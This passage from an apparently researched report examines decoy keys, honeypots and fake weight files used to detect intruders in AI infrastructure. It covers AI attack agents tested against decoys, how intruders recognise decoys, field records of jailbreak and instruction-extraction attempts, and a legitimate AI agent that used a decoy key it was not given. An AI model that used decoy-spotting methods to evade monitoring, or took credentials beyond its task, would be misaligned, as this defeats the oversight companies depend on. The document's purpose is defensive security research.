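The results on the 20 new applications matter most, because Roh and colleagues had developed the defence on the other 40. ARTEX's attack succeeded on the isolated copy in about half of its runs against the defence. Like the agents in Horizon3's questionnaire, ARTEX sometimes recognised one decoy and fell for another. In five runs, it labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as real.

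The decoys were only partly responsible for the result. The program also redirected visitors who attacked any page the AI model had predicted to be weak, even if they had touched no decoy. The program could also tell visitors apart easily, because each attacker had a separate connection. On a public website, an attacker could change address and start again as a new visitor.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared using decoys with fixing the weakness, which most other tests do not do. In an initial trial, a small AI model found a real key on a page meant for developers. It stole the protected records in six requests and never touched the decoys, which were placed elsewhere. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model in three set-ups.

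| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which the system blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy key in place of the real one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent every theft. The decoy added no protection beyond that, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The agent had instructions on where to look, so this result shows only that it would use a key it found, not that it would find one unaided. The models were also far smaller than the ones that capable attackers use. Still, the initial trial is direct evidence for placing decoys on an intruder's likely route, because an agent that already has a working key has no reason to explore.

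Ghifiardi also tested the speed of an automatic response on Google Cloud. After an attacker logged in to a honeypot, the system refused their next attempt to export records about 0.3 seconds after the login began. All 100 requests from an honest user succeeded. The honeypot sent its alert directly to the program that controlled access, which avoided the delay of minutes that a cloud audit log can add. The test was a single run in a small laboratory set-up, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform under normal traffic.

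In another test, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi's system blocks a client for only 15 minutes, which limits the damage in such cases. A company can also deliberately set decoys for its own AI agents to contain them, as Anthropic's December 2026 work on honeytokens describes.

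## Intruders who check whether an object is a decoy

The attackers in these tests lost nothing by setting off an alarm, but a real intruder may lose access that took weeks to gain. A careful intruder therefore has good reason to examine a key or a server before using it, which security researchers call fingerprinting. Bridges and colleagues describe an early case from 2004, in which spammers used a program called Honeypot Hunter. The spammers connected through other people's servers to hide themselves, and the program filtered out servers that only pretended to make the connections.

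### What gives a decoy away

A decoy's origin can expose it, especially if thousands of defenders install the same software and never change its settings, because their honeypots then display the same greeting and contain the same user accounts. Defenders can change these defaults, and Bridges and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to the greetings, files and network services of Cowrie, a popular open-source honeypot, made it significantly harder to recognise. A decoy's location can also expose it. An industrial controller at a cloud provider looks suspicious because real controllers are physical devices in factories, but intruders expect to find inference servers in the cloud. Intruders could once identify some cloud honeytokens without raising an alarm. Thinkst has since added a scheduled check of AWS's credential reports, which can reveal uses missing from the log, and now also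 offers decoys that sit in the customer's own account.

An intruder may suspect a decoy whose age doesn't fit its surroundings. A two-year-old key stands out in a company that replaces its keys every three months, and so does a folder of supposedly old models that were all added on the same afternoon. The defender can plant decoys gradually and replace or update them on the same schedule as the real assets.

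Lack of normal use is harder to hide, because a good decoy is something that nobody uses. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) considers a defender who simulates activity on a honeypot, for example by sending it traffic. The simulation can leave its own traces, such as traffic that all comes from one automated source when a real machine would have many human users. If the decoy is a weight file, the alert rule also has to exclude the simulated reads, and an intruder could avoid detection by making their own reads fit that exclusion. Imitating something that people rarely use, such as an archived model, is usually better.

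Contents that are too tidy or don't fit the organisation may reveal a decoy. Language models can help by writing varied and plausible material, but they make mistakes in longer exchanges. In an experiment described by Bridges and colleagues, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 replies that GPT-3.5 had written for an imitation command line, and found only 52% convincing. Newer models would presumably do better. Text addressed to AI agents can also reveal a decoy, since agents are getting better at noticing and rejecting planted instructions. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoid such text. They are based on real, working services and ask for something a real service might require, such as a written record of a change before they release a credential.

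An intruder can also send requests to a decoy server and watch how it behaves. If a language model generates the server's replies, it can write a message confirming that a download succeeded, but no file arrives and no traffic leaves the machine. Response times can also be unrealistic, a weakness that InferD's developers acknowledge in their honeypot. Running the real software solves most of these problems, but the result is a high-interaction honeypot, which must be isolated and supervised.

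Many ways of checking whether an object is a decoy trigger the alarm, because the intruder has to connect to the server or read the file. Clues that an intruder can see without opening the decoy are more dangerous to the defender. These include the decoy's name and date in a list, or a setup script that describes it as fake.

### How many honeypots researchers could recognise

The largest measurements concern honeypots on the open internet. Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, found that many of these honeypots shared a weakness. The honeypots' developers had used ready-made software libraries to handle network connections, and these libraries respond slightly differently from the servers that the honeypots imitate. The differences appear at the start of a connection, before a visitor logs in, so convincing fake files don't hide them.

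Vetterl and Clayton scanned about 3.3 billion internet addresses and recognised 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 of them. Of these honeypots, 3,660 imitated web servers, 2,779 imitated the remote login service SSH, and 1,166 imitated its older counterpart, Telnet. Most were at well-known cloud providers (Vetterl, 2019, *We know where you live*).

Many operators had also failed to update their honeypots. Only 39% of the SSH honeypots included improvements that their developers had released seven months earlier. Of 758 copies of the Kippo honeypot, 72% still had a giveaway that had been public for 44 months. Updating would have removed that giveaway, but Vetterl and Clayton argue that the problem with the libraries needs a new design.

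Later searches found more honeypots. Morishita and colleagues recognised over 19,000 from 20 characteristic default responses, according to a summary by Bridges and colleagues. Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021), in *Gotta catch 'em all*, combined several methods in a scan of 2.9 billion addresses and found 21,855 honeypots. The studies covered different sets of honeypots, so the rising counts don't show that honeypots became easier to recognise.

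The counts also do not measure what share of all honeypots an intruder could recognise. Srinivasa and colleagues report that their method detects 100% of honeypots, but they mean 100% of the 21,855 they found. They left out high-interaction honeypots, and nobody knows how many well-disguised honeypots they missed.

The comparison with ready-made services is more informative. An intruder who relied on information that other companies had already collected, without contacting the honeypots, would have recognised only 33.9% of the 21,855. Such services also mistake real machines for honeypots. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, scores each address by how likely it is to be a honeypot. *WiP* cites a study of industrial systems in which 70.3% of the machines that Shodan marked as probable honeypots really were, so an intruder who trusted the score would have avoided some real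 targets.

None of these searches covered honeytokens or decoys inside private networks, so they provide little evidence of how easily an intruder could recognise a fake key or weight file. Even the 97% recognition rate that Cordeiro and colleagues measured for briefed AI agents was for open-source honeypots, whose code anyone can study in advance. Intruders don't have that advantage when a company writes its own decoys.

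### When checking is worth the trouble

An intruder who can recognise decoys may not bother to check for them. In *Calibrated Bait*, published in September 2026, the economist Joshua Gans models the choice of whether to use an object that may be a decoy, leave it alone or check it first.

Suppose the object is a key. Let G be the intruder's gain from using a real key, L the loss from using a decoy, and q the share of decoys among all the keys. If real and fake keys look alike, q is also the chance that any particular key is fake. On average, using a key without checking gains the intruder

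(1 − q)G − qL.

An intruder gains nothing by leaving a key alone, so using it is worthwhile until the share of decoys, q, exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the value of a real key to the intruder and L is the loss from an alarm. For example, if a real key is worth $30,000 and an alarm costs the intruder $10,000, the intruder will use keys until the share of decoys exceeds 75%. A company with ten real keys could therefore plant up to 30 decoys, since a 31st would make intruders prefer to leave all the keys alone. With 30 decoys, three quarters of the keys that intruders find and try will raise an alarm.

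The 75% share of decoys that gets the company the most alerts also gives the intruder the strongest reason to check whether a key is real. Assume for simplicity that a check is always right and raises no alarm. If decoys are rare enough that the intruder would use the key without checking, a check helps only by preventing a loss when the key is fake. This is worth qL on average, which rises with the share of decoys. If decoys are so common that the intruder would otherwise leave the key alone, a check helps only by revealing that a key is real. This is worth (1 − q)G on average, which falls as the share rises. A check is therefore worth the most where the two values are equal, which is the share at which the intruder is just willing to use an unchecked key. There it is worth GL/(G + L), or $7,500 in the example.

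The result therefore depends on how much money, time and effort the intruder must spend on a check. The table shows how this applies to the company with ten real keys.

| Cost of a check | Most decoys the company can plant before intruders start checking or leave | Share of tried keys that raise an alarm | Decoys needed to make intruders leave every key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 30 | 75% | 31 |
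| $5,000 | 10 | 50% | 51 |
| $500 | None | None | 591 |

When a check costs $8,000, that is more than it could save an intruder, so intruders never check and the company can plant all 30 decoys. At $5,000, intruders would check if there were 30 decoys. The company gets more alerts by planting only ten, because a check then saves the intruder no more than it costs. At $500, even one decoy among ten real keys makes checking worthwhile, since a check saves the intruder $909 on average. Intruders then check every key and use only the real ones. A company with a thousand real keys could still hide about 50 decoys among them, but only one in 20 of the keys tried would raise an alarm.

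In all three cases, an intruder who finds a real key uses it. The main consequence of Gans's model is therefore that easier checking can reduce alerts without reducing attacks on real assets. A security team that saw its alerts fall from ten a year to two might think fewer intruders were getting in, when just as many were getting in but had better tools for spotting decoys.

Intruders lose more from an alarm if the company evicts them sooner, so a faster response gives them more reason to check whether an object is a decoy. In the $5,000 case, doubling the loss to $20,000 would cut the number of decoys the company can plant without prompting checks from ten to three. A faster response is still worth having because it limits the damage after each alert, but the company may get fewer alerts.

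The company can do more by making silent checks impossible. If checking a decoy raises the same alarm as using it, an intruder who checks suffers the same loss and has also spent effort on the check, so checking never benefits the intruder, however easy it is. This is a strong reason to alert on the smallest contact with a decoy, including a request that only looks up a key's owner or a file's size.

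Gans's reasoning fits a patient human thief better than it fits many AI agents. In *Hacking the Hackers*, AI models still marked most of the traps they recognised as targets to attack. That may be poor judgement, but it can also make sense for an attacker with little to lose. If an alarm costs the attacker $1,000 because it can start again from another machine, and a real key is worth $30,000, trying a key is worthwhile until about 97% of them are fake.

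Attackers on the open internet may also have little need to check whether a system is a decoy. Srinivasa and colleagues found 21,855 honeypots and more than 354,000 real systems that looked vulnerable, or about 16 real systems for every honeypot. Inside a company, the defender chooses the share of decoys, and an intruder has to guess it.

### When suspicion protects real assets

An intruder who overestimates the number of decoys can help the defender by avoiding real assets or wasting time checking them. In the Tularosa study, warning participants about deception reduced the number of successful attacks they reported, even on networks without decoys.

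*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) reports a similar effect in an AI agent searching software for security flaws. The paper tests RedHerring, which adds fake flaws to source code. When an agent running Qwen3.8-Flash was told that the code might contain decoys, it found fewer real flaws even in code without any. In code with decoys, it spent less effort on them than an unwarned agent did, but they still took up about 30% of the text it generated. It also confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an equally warned agent working on code without decoys. Checking suspected fakes takes effort, and an agent that treats real flaws as suspect will miss some of them.

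Caution also had a drawback in *Stinging the Swarm* (2026), which describes AI agents attacking a honeypot that imitates industrial control equipment. One group of agents, labelled "paranoid", revealed nothing about itself before the system isolated it. But only 12% of these agents kept attacking after meeting resistance, compared with 55% of the most persistent group, and the paper rates the paranoid group as the least effective of the four tested.

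A defender can exploit suspicion more directly by making real systems look like honeypots. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) covers several mathematical models of this tactic, some of which include the cost of the disguise. Tracebit's fake report, which labelled vulnerable resources as decoys, works on the same principle. This tactic is a poor way to protect model weights, because the disguise could confuse the company's own staff, and a thief who checks and finds the weights genuine has lost only a little time.

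Better checking also makes decoys less effective at scaring intruders away. In one example in *Deception by Design* (2015), an attacker who can't recognise honeypots withdraws from every system once about half of them are fake. An attacker who can sometimes recognise them doesn't withdraw at that point, and the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to about −2 on the paper's scale. Similarly, the company with ten real keys needs 31 decoys to deter intruders when checks cost $8,000, but 591 when they cost $500.

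### Whether to announce decoys

Announcing decoys raises the share of keys that intruders expect to be decoys, without adding any. The effect depends on how far their estimate moves. At the company with ten real keys and ten decoys, where a check costs $5,000, an intruder who correctly estimates the share at 50% will use keys without checking. If an announcement raises the estimate to 60%, the intruder will start checking, and the company will lose its alerts while its real keys remain just as exposed. The intruder will leave all the keys alone only if the estimate rises much higher, such as to 90%.

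Intruders will also tolerate more decoys when the target is more valuable. An intruder who expects to gain $10 million from stolen weights, and to lose $10,000 if an alarm sounds, would be willing to act even if 99.9% of the files were fake. Announcing the decoys is therefore more likely to deter an opportunist, who can easily attack someone else, than a thief who wants one company's model. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the intruders who stayed away. However, Britain's NCSC considered in its trials whether decoys influence attackers' behaviour, according to ITPro.

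For a company that mainly wants early warning, announcing decoys has a modest benefit and a real risk of fewer alerts. The risk is smaller if any contact with a decoy triggers an alarm, because participants in the Tularosa study who were warned about decoys tried to log in to them less often but still touched them.

Complete secrecy is difficult, since some of the staff who know about the decoys will eventually leave. The company can admit in general terms that it uses decoys, as Anthropic has done, and keep their types, number, locations and supplier secret. A general statement may make an intruder hesitate over every file without revealing which clues to look for, as a list of products would.

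A company could also claim to have decoys when it has none. The bluff might discourage some opportunists, but it would give no warning of the intruders who came anyway.

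## What decoys have recorded on the open internet

In 2026, several groups published records of what strangers did with decoy AI servers and planted keys. Anyone on the internet could reach most of these decoys, so the records describe automated scanning much better than an intruder targeting one company.

### Who visits an imitation model server

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD, their imitation of AI services, on one ordinary server from May to July 2026. They didn't advertise it, but the first visitors arrived within hours. In eight weeks, it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries.

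Seventy-one percent of these addresses sent only one request. The remaining 680 or so averaged about 33 each. Requests for the list of available models or the server's front page made up 64% of the total, and a substantial share of the addresses belonged to well-known services that scan the whole internet. Most of this traffic shows only that the server was visible.

Most visitors to the imitation Ollama server who named a model asked for open ones such as Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, in sizes that run on consumer graphics cards. Hammouchi and Lenzini suggest that these visitors wanted cheap computing capacity rather than the most capable models. They also note that the decoy influenced this result, because a server that looks like Ollama attracts programs that look for small open models. Someone who wanted a company's unreleased weights would have had no reason to look there.

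The most serious traffic was 601 requests from three addresses, carrying a program designed to steal cloud credentials, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and many other services. The first version came from a mobile network in Tunisia. Three days later, a larger version that also covered Microsoft's Azure arrived from two rented machines in Germany. All three senders used the same unusual software label, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single operator. The two versions are good evidence that somebody is developing tools to steal credentials from AI servers, but traffic from three addresses to one server is too little to establish how common such tools are.

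Nobody used InferD's planted keys, but this is only weak evidence that thieves ignore such keys, because they had little chance to find them. Hammouchi and Lenzini add that a capable AI agent might have recognised the imitation and left. The record is also incomplete, because InferD flagged code that visitors sent to its imitation of the notebook software Jupyter but didn't save it.

Lenhard describes a larger trial by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. In late October 2026, Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM, another program for running models. Each looked as if its owner had accidentally left it open to everyone. The first malicious request came within five hours, and within a week the decoys were getting visits from 700 to 1,000 addresses a day. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

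The last column below is the estimated number of requests of each type divided by the number of addresses that sent them. Some addresses sent several types.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking which models and versions were present | 76.5% | 9,853 | 33 |
| Looking for secrets and settings files | 7.5% | 1,362 | 24 |
| Attacking other software | 6.4% | 1,427 | 19 |
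| Using the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 | 39 |
| Trying to defeat a model's safety training or extract its instructions | 1.8% | 32 | 240 |
| Looking for servers that give AI agents tools | 1.4% | 2,161 | 3 |
| Tampering with models or settings | 0.7% | 342 | 9 |

A few persistent visitors can distort request counts. Attempts to defeat safety training or extract instructions accounted for more requests than searches for agent tools, but they came from 32 addresses, compared with 2,161 for the searches. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times, which was 1.5% of all requests to the 14 decoys.

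Only about 6% of the addresses asked a model for output, and many of their requests were tests of whether a real model was there. The most common test was a riddle about sheep running away from a farmer, and its numbers kept changing, so a prepared answer would be wrong. This weakens Hammouchi and Lenzini's argument that only a fairly careful intruder would test whether InferD can reason. On Vectoral's decoys, the test was a routine step for people who wanted to use a model. InferD would have failed it, and may have lost many of the visitors who came to steal model access.

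One campaign tried to save a new version of the model on the server, with instructions never to refuse a request. Visitors also sent about 40 requests to read the machine's system files, and three senders tried to use the decoy to scan Vectoral's internal network. Others tried to replace the model with one of their own. Lenhard considers this the most novel attack in the trial but doesn't say how many visitors attempted it. An attacker who controls a model's answers could change the commands the model sends to users' coding tools and so take over the users' computers.

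### What visitors do once they get in

A decoy that lets visitors run commands attracts the same scanners, but it also records what the few serious intruders do next. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises other researchers' trial of a decoy server that offered tools to AI agents and required no password. About 1,000 sources reached the server between May and July 2026. Of these, 596 used the Model Context Protocol, which such servers use, and only 24 went on to exploit the server.

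Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Nineteen of them looked for credentials. Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials on AWS, in two cases to run AI models on Amazon Bedrock. InferD was online during the same months, but nobody used its keys. The most likely reason is that this decoy let visitors open files and secrets, while InferD gave them nothing to find.

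Calls to the decoy's tools rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Data from a single decoy can't show whether attacks on such servers were increasing or more scanners had added this one to their lists.

Sekoia, a security company, published a more detailed record of one intruder in October 2026. Its decoy ran Flowise, a program for building AI applications that connects a model to databases, credentials and other tools. The intruder stole the server's credentials, then tried to turn its AI agent into an assistant for attacking other targets and gave it reconnaissance data. A company that counted only stolen files would miss this misuse of the agent. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but other companies have seen similar behaviour. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports, based on a worldwide fleet of decoys, that intruders used exposed AI servers to run autonomous attack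 agents against real organisations without the server owners' knowledge.

Intruders also have more familiar aims. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who broke into decoy AI servers and looked for keys to model providers. Some then installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Wiz, Zenity and Sekoia all sell security products, and each chose which intrusions to describe, so their accounts are better evidence of what intruders do than of how often they do it.

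### Keys that thieves try within seconds

The GrokBot case shows how quickly an automated attacker can act on a key. hrbrmstr had put decoy AWS keys from Tracebit in fake settings files on a small set of honeypots. Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, machines rented from Google Cloud collected dozens of these keys. The machines posed as AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot, to get past simple filters. They also looked for the settings files of AI coding tools such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and Aider.

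On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds began sending requests to Bedrock for the cheapest model that Amazon sells. It sent 19 in all. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took one key and sent one such request ten seconds later. AWS refused all 20 requests.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. hrbrmstr gives the number of stolen keys as both 53 and 52, and describes attempts on Bedrock only for those two days, so it isn't clear that the thief tried every key. A second operator used stolen keys to check limits on AWS's email and text-message services, making 34 requests in one second. hrbrmstr reports a total of 25 refused requests for both operators, which is too low to be consistent with these details. The honeypots also seem to have created new keys each time a visitor requested a file. If so, the number of stolen keys mostly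 reflects how many files the thief requested.

The ten-second delay is the more reliable figure because AWS's records show when someone used a key. With a delay that short, a decoy key can raise an alarm while the thief's program is still searching the same machine. A defender who relied on log files would still face the audit log's usual delay.

The Brussels theft also shows why a decoy key is useful even on a decoy server. The honeypots' own logs contain no trace of that machine, and their last entry is from 20 minutes before the theft, so the key's alarm was the only sign of the theft. hrbrmstr doesn't know how the machine reached the file, whether one person or several controlled the Google Cloud machines, or what they wanted the model access for.

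### Two million prompts with secrets inside

Dragos, an industrial security company, acted as a customer of AI services and put fake secrets in its prompts, where no scanner could find them. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the company used two million prompts and found breaches at three providers.

Prompts containing decoy secrets went to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The secrets were AWS keys, host names, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that each secret appeared in only one request, which let Dragos trace leaks across about 2,000 routes between a customer and a model.

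A prompt on such a route can pass through several companies, each of which can read the whole prompt. OpenRouter, for example, forwards customers' requests to inference providers, the companies that run the models. Some requests also pass through resellers. Several hundred of the routes that Dragos traced ran through a system that nobody could identify.

Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create their own users. The keys eventually appeared in tens of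 thousands of requests to AWS. On 1 November, the same attackers began using ARTEX as well.

A couple of hundred keys is only about one for every 10,000 prompts, which helps to explain why Dragos needed so many decoys. A researcher who sent a few prompts a day might easily have sent none while the attackers were copying. The ratio isn't the rate at which AI services leak, because the thefts were concentrated at a few providers and Dragos could detect only the secrets that somebody used.

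The attackers almost certainly copied other customers' prompts too, since the providers handled those in the same way. That makes this the strongest field evidence so far that planted secrets can warn of theft from AI companies. An outsider with no access to the three businesses' systems discovered intrusions that the businesses didn't know about.

Some of the secrets that someone touched had been exposed without a break-in. Some requests went through a marketplace where the cheapest seller wins each job, and sellers could record and read the prompts. Dragos traced some sellers to what looked like home internet connections, from which they tried the planted passwords on the researchers' test servers. One Chinese AI lab's systems collected links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two thirds of those with a "zero data retention" setting. Under that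 setting, a provider promises not to keep prompts after processing them.

The links were much weaker evidence than the keys. The Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had seen the rest of the prompts. If that is right, an opened link could show that a privacy promise was broken without showing that there was an intruder. Many programs open links to check whether they are dangerous. Some security scanners also test keys, but they have no reason to try to create new users with them.

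OpenRouter responded on 22 November. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. For some endpoints this was only a precaution, and the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named the three breached companies either, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the same three. OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously.

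An earlier, smaller study had similar results. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* summarises tests of 428 services that forward requests to AI models, 400 of them free. Seventeen (4%) accessed the researchers' AWS keys, and one took cryptocurrency from a decoy wallet. The services that did this were dishonest or compromised, whereas Dragos also found thieves inside companies that seem to have been honest.

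### What the records have in common

Credentials attracted thieves in almost every trial. On Vectoral's decoys, visitors from 12% of addresses looked for secrets or settings files, although the servers advertised only free use of a model. Most of the intruders who exploited the decoy tool server did the same. These results support planting decoy keys on and around AI servers, but they are much weaker evidence for planting fake weight files, since InferD and Vectoral's decoys had no private weights to offer.

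The trials differ in who could reach the decoys and in what the figures count.

| Decoys | Who could reach them | What the figures count | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferD | Anyone who scanned the server | Requests and addresses | How thieves use keys they find |
| Vectoral's servers | Anyone who scanned them | Requests and addresses | How many operators were behind the addresses |
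| The GrokBot honeypots | Anyone who requested the exposed files | Stolen keys and attempts to use them | Whether the thief tried every key |
| Sekoia's server | Anyone who found it | The actions of one intruder | How common such intruders are |
| Dragos's prompts | Companies that handled them, and anyone who broke in | Secrets that somebody used | Thefts in which nobody used a secret |

The delay between theft and use also varied. The GrokBot thief needed ten seconds, while thieves at the breached AI providers took hours to try their first keys. McDaniel reports that programs came back for some of Dragos's links two or three days after the request. The GrokBot program was probably faster because it was looking specifically for key files, whereas somebody who copies a large batch of prompts first has to search it for secrets. A company that plants a decoy key among private documents should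 therefore expect the longer delay, and an hour without an alert doesn't mean that nobody has copied the documents.

### Why scanners say little about an intruder inside

Public decoys record scanners, which try millions of addresses and attack whatever answers. However long they run, they won't record an intruder who has already chosen one company's model as the target, because that intruder doesn't need to scan the internet and may enter with an employee's stolen key.

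Even a targeted thief who visited public servers would be hard to find among the scanners. If one visitor in 10,000 were such a thief, there would be about a 79% chance that none of InferD's 2,342 addresses belonged to one. If one did appear, their first request for a list of models would look the same as everyone else's.

Internal decoys might catch a smaller share of intruders than public decoys do, because an intruder who has worked to get into a company has more to lose from an alarm than the GrokBot operator did. But that intruder also has to explore an unfamiliar account, as the AI agents in Tracebit's tests did, and could trigger a decoy while exploring. We can't tell from the public records which effect is stronger.

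Records from decoys on the open internet also don't give a false-alarm rate for internal decoys. Each of Vectoral's servers received about 1,100 requests a day, nearly all from strangers who couldn't reach a decoy inside a private account.

Information about how thieves search once they are in does carry over. The program sent to InferD and the GrokBot file list show which settings files thieves expect to contain AI keys, and a defender can plant decoys in the same places. Sysdig recorded an AI attack agent that listed storage buckets and then opened files whose names suggested credentials. That agent would likely have opened a plainly named file containing a decoy key. Its choice of files is consistent with the questionnaire results, in which AI models readily took obvious bait.

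### The search for an internal case

No published case appears to show an AI company detecting a break-in through a decoy planted in its own private systems. The closest is a leak at Together AI, which runs models for other companies. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes how the company had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing in a private repository. Most dated from four days in June and July 2026. One of the company's AI coding agents then mistakenly published a credential for the repository, and an outsider used it to download the samples.

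Those samples contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The outsider tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. OpenRouter lists Together's notice among the responses to Dragos's research, so the decoys were probably part of that study. Internal decoys are meant to be taken by an intruder from a company's private storage, as these were, but Together hadn't planted them and didn't know about them. Any alarm would have gone to the researchers, who then had to work out whose system had leaked and persuade its owner to act.

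NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes another intrusion at an AI company. In November, an intruder used a flaw in the company's inference software to take over one server, then reached internal systems. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat product and got into 18 AI agents on an older deployment. Decoys might have helped here. Old systems are good places for them, because few staff still use those systems and an intruder may expect weaker protection there.

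Evidence from inside other kinds of company is also scarce. Grafana Labs' decoy key is the clearest case, since the company has explained how the intruder triggered it and what the intruder had reached. A dispute over the security company Resecurity shows how hard such accounts can be to check. Attackers claimed to have stolen its employee records and client data. Resecurity replied that they had entered only a honeypot full of invented data, where it had watched them make 188,000 requests, according to Cyberwarzone's *Resecurity honeypot trap sparks breach debate*. The attackers insist that the data was real. The realistic fake records that help a honeypot fool intruders make it harder for a company to prove to outsiders that nothing real was lost.

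## What an alert shows about an intruder's aims

A decoy alert seldom shows what the intruder was after. It helps to ask four separate questions: was the decoy accessed, which identity accessed it, who was using that identity, and what did they want?

The table applies these questions to the earlier example, in which someone used a training machine's key to read part of a decoy weight file at 02:14.

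| Question | Evidence in the alert | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a touch? | A log entry for a read of the decoy | Yes |
| Which identity made it? | The role `training-node` and the name of one machine's session | That machine's temporary key |
| Who was behind it? | An unknown outside address, and a program name that the sender can set | Unknown |
| What did they want? | The name of the file, and 8 MB read | Possibly the weights |

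An alert is strong evidence that someone touched the decoy and of which identity they used, because the cloud provider checks the key before it writes the log entry. The responder may still have to trace the identity. A person or program that takes on an AWS role can usually choose the session name, so an intruder could pick someone else's name. The responder then has to find the earlier log entry that shows which identity took on the role. With a decoy key, the log shows only a fake user, so the responder has to rely on the record of where the key was hidden.

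An alert shows which identity was used, but not necessarily who used it. A criminal, a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its task could be using the training machine's key, and the log entry could look the same in each case.

The incident record should therefore list the four answers separately. It can state as fact that somebody used a training machine's key to read a decoy weight file, but it should label "somebody tried to steal our model" as a guess, because managers, insurers and the police may repeat it as a fact.

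### What a read of a fake weight file suggests

Bayes' rule can show how much one touch of a decoy should change a defender's view of the intruder's aim. Suppose that 70% of the intruders who get into a company's cloud account want to resell access to AI models, 20% copy everything they find, and 10% are looking for model weights. Suppose that 5% of the resellers would read a fake weight file, compared with 60% of each of the other two groups. These figures are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured them.

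| Kind of intruder | Number among 1,000 intruders | Number who read the fake file | Share of those who read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resells model access | 700 | 35 | 16% |
| Copies everything | 200 | 120 | 56% |
| Seeks weights | 100 | 60 | 28% |

The read raises the chance that the intruder is looking for weights from 10% to 28%. An indiscriminate copier is still twice as likely as a weight seeker, the same ratio as before the alert, because both are equally likely to open the file. The read does make it unlikely that the intruder is a reseller.

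The calculation also assumes that an intruder caused the alert. If intruders cause only 26% of alerts, as in an earlier example, the chance that a given alert comes from someone seeking weights is about 7%.

The answer depends on the starting assumptions. A company with a famous unreleased model might expect 30% of its intruders to want the weights, 20% to copy everything and 50% to resell access. After the same read, it would put the chance that the intruder wants the weights at 55%. Two analysts with different assumptions could draw opposite conclusions from the same log entry, and they couldn't tell from the entry alone who was right.

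The responder doesn't need to determine the intruder's aim before acting. An intruder who copies everything will take the real weights too, and the two groups that would take them make up 84% of those who read the fake file. Blocking access to the real weights is the right first step for both. The intruder's aim matters more for later decisions, such as which other systems to search, whom to warn, and whether to expect another attempt.

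### Decoys that separate aims

To tell a copier from a weight seeker, the defender needs a decoy that only one of them would take. A fake set of private training data might work. Suppose that, among intruders who have read the fake weights, 90% of copiers would also read the fake data, but only 10% of weight seekers and 5% of resellers would.

If the intruder reads both decoys, the chance that they are a copier rises from 56% to 93%. If they read the decoy weights but ignore the decoy data, the chance that they are seeking weights rises from 28% to 54%. The company could add a decoy key for an AI model service, which perhaps 80% of resellers, 50% of copiers and 20% of weight seekers would try. If an intruder read the weights but ignored both the data and the key, the chance that they were seeking weights would be 77%.

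These untouched decoys are evidence of the intruder's aims only if the intruder had found them and had time to use them. If the responder locks the intruder out after the first read, the fake data and the key stay untouched whatever the intruder wanted, so the estimate remains 28%.

The next table lists suggested decoys for several intruder aims. Each alert has at least one other plausible explanation, so a pattern of alerts across several decoys is better evidence of an aim than an alert from one.

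| Possible aim | Decoy | Behaviour that fits the aim | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights | A dummy model folder | Checks the configuration and headers, then copies every shard | A script is copying the whole bucket |
| Steal training data | A fake private dataset | Opens a few records, then copies the rest | The intruder is searching the data for passwords |
| Use or resell AI models | A decoy key for a model service | Sends a request to a cheap model | The intruder is only testing the key |
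| Get free computing | A decoy role that appears able to start large machines | Tries to start machines with graphics processors | The intruder wants a base for other attacks |
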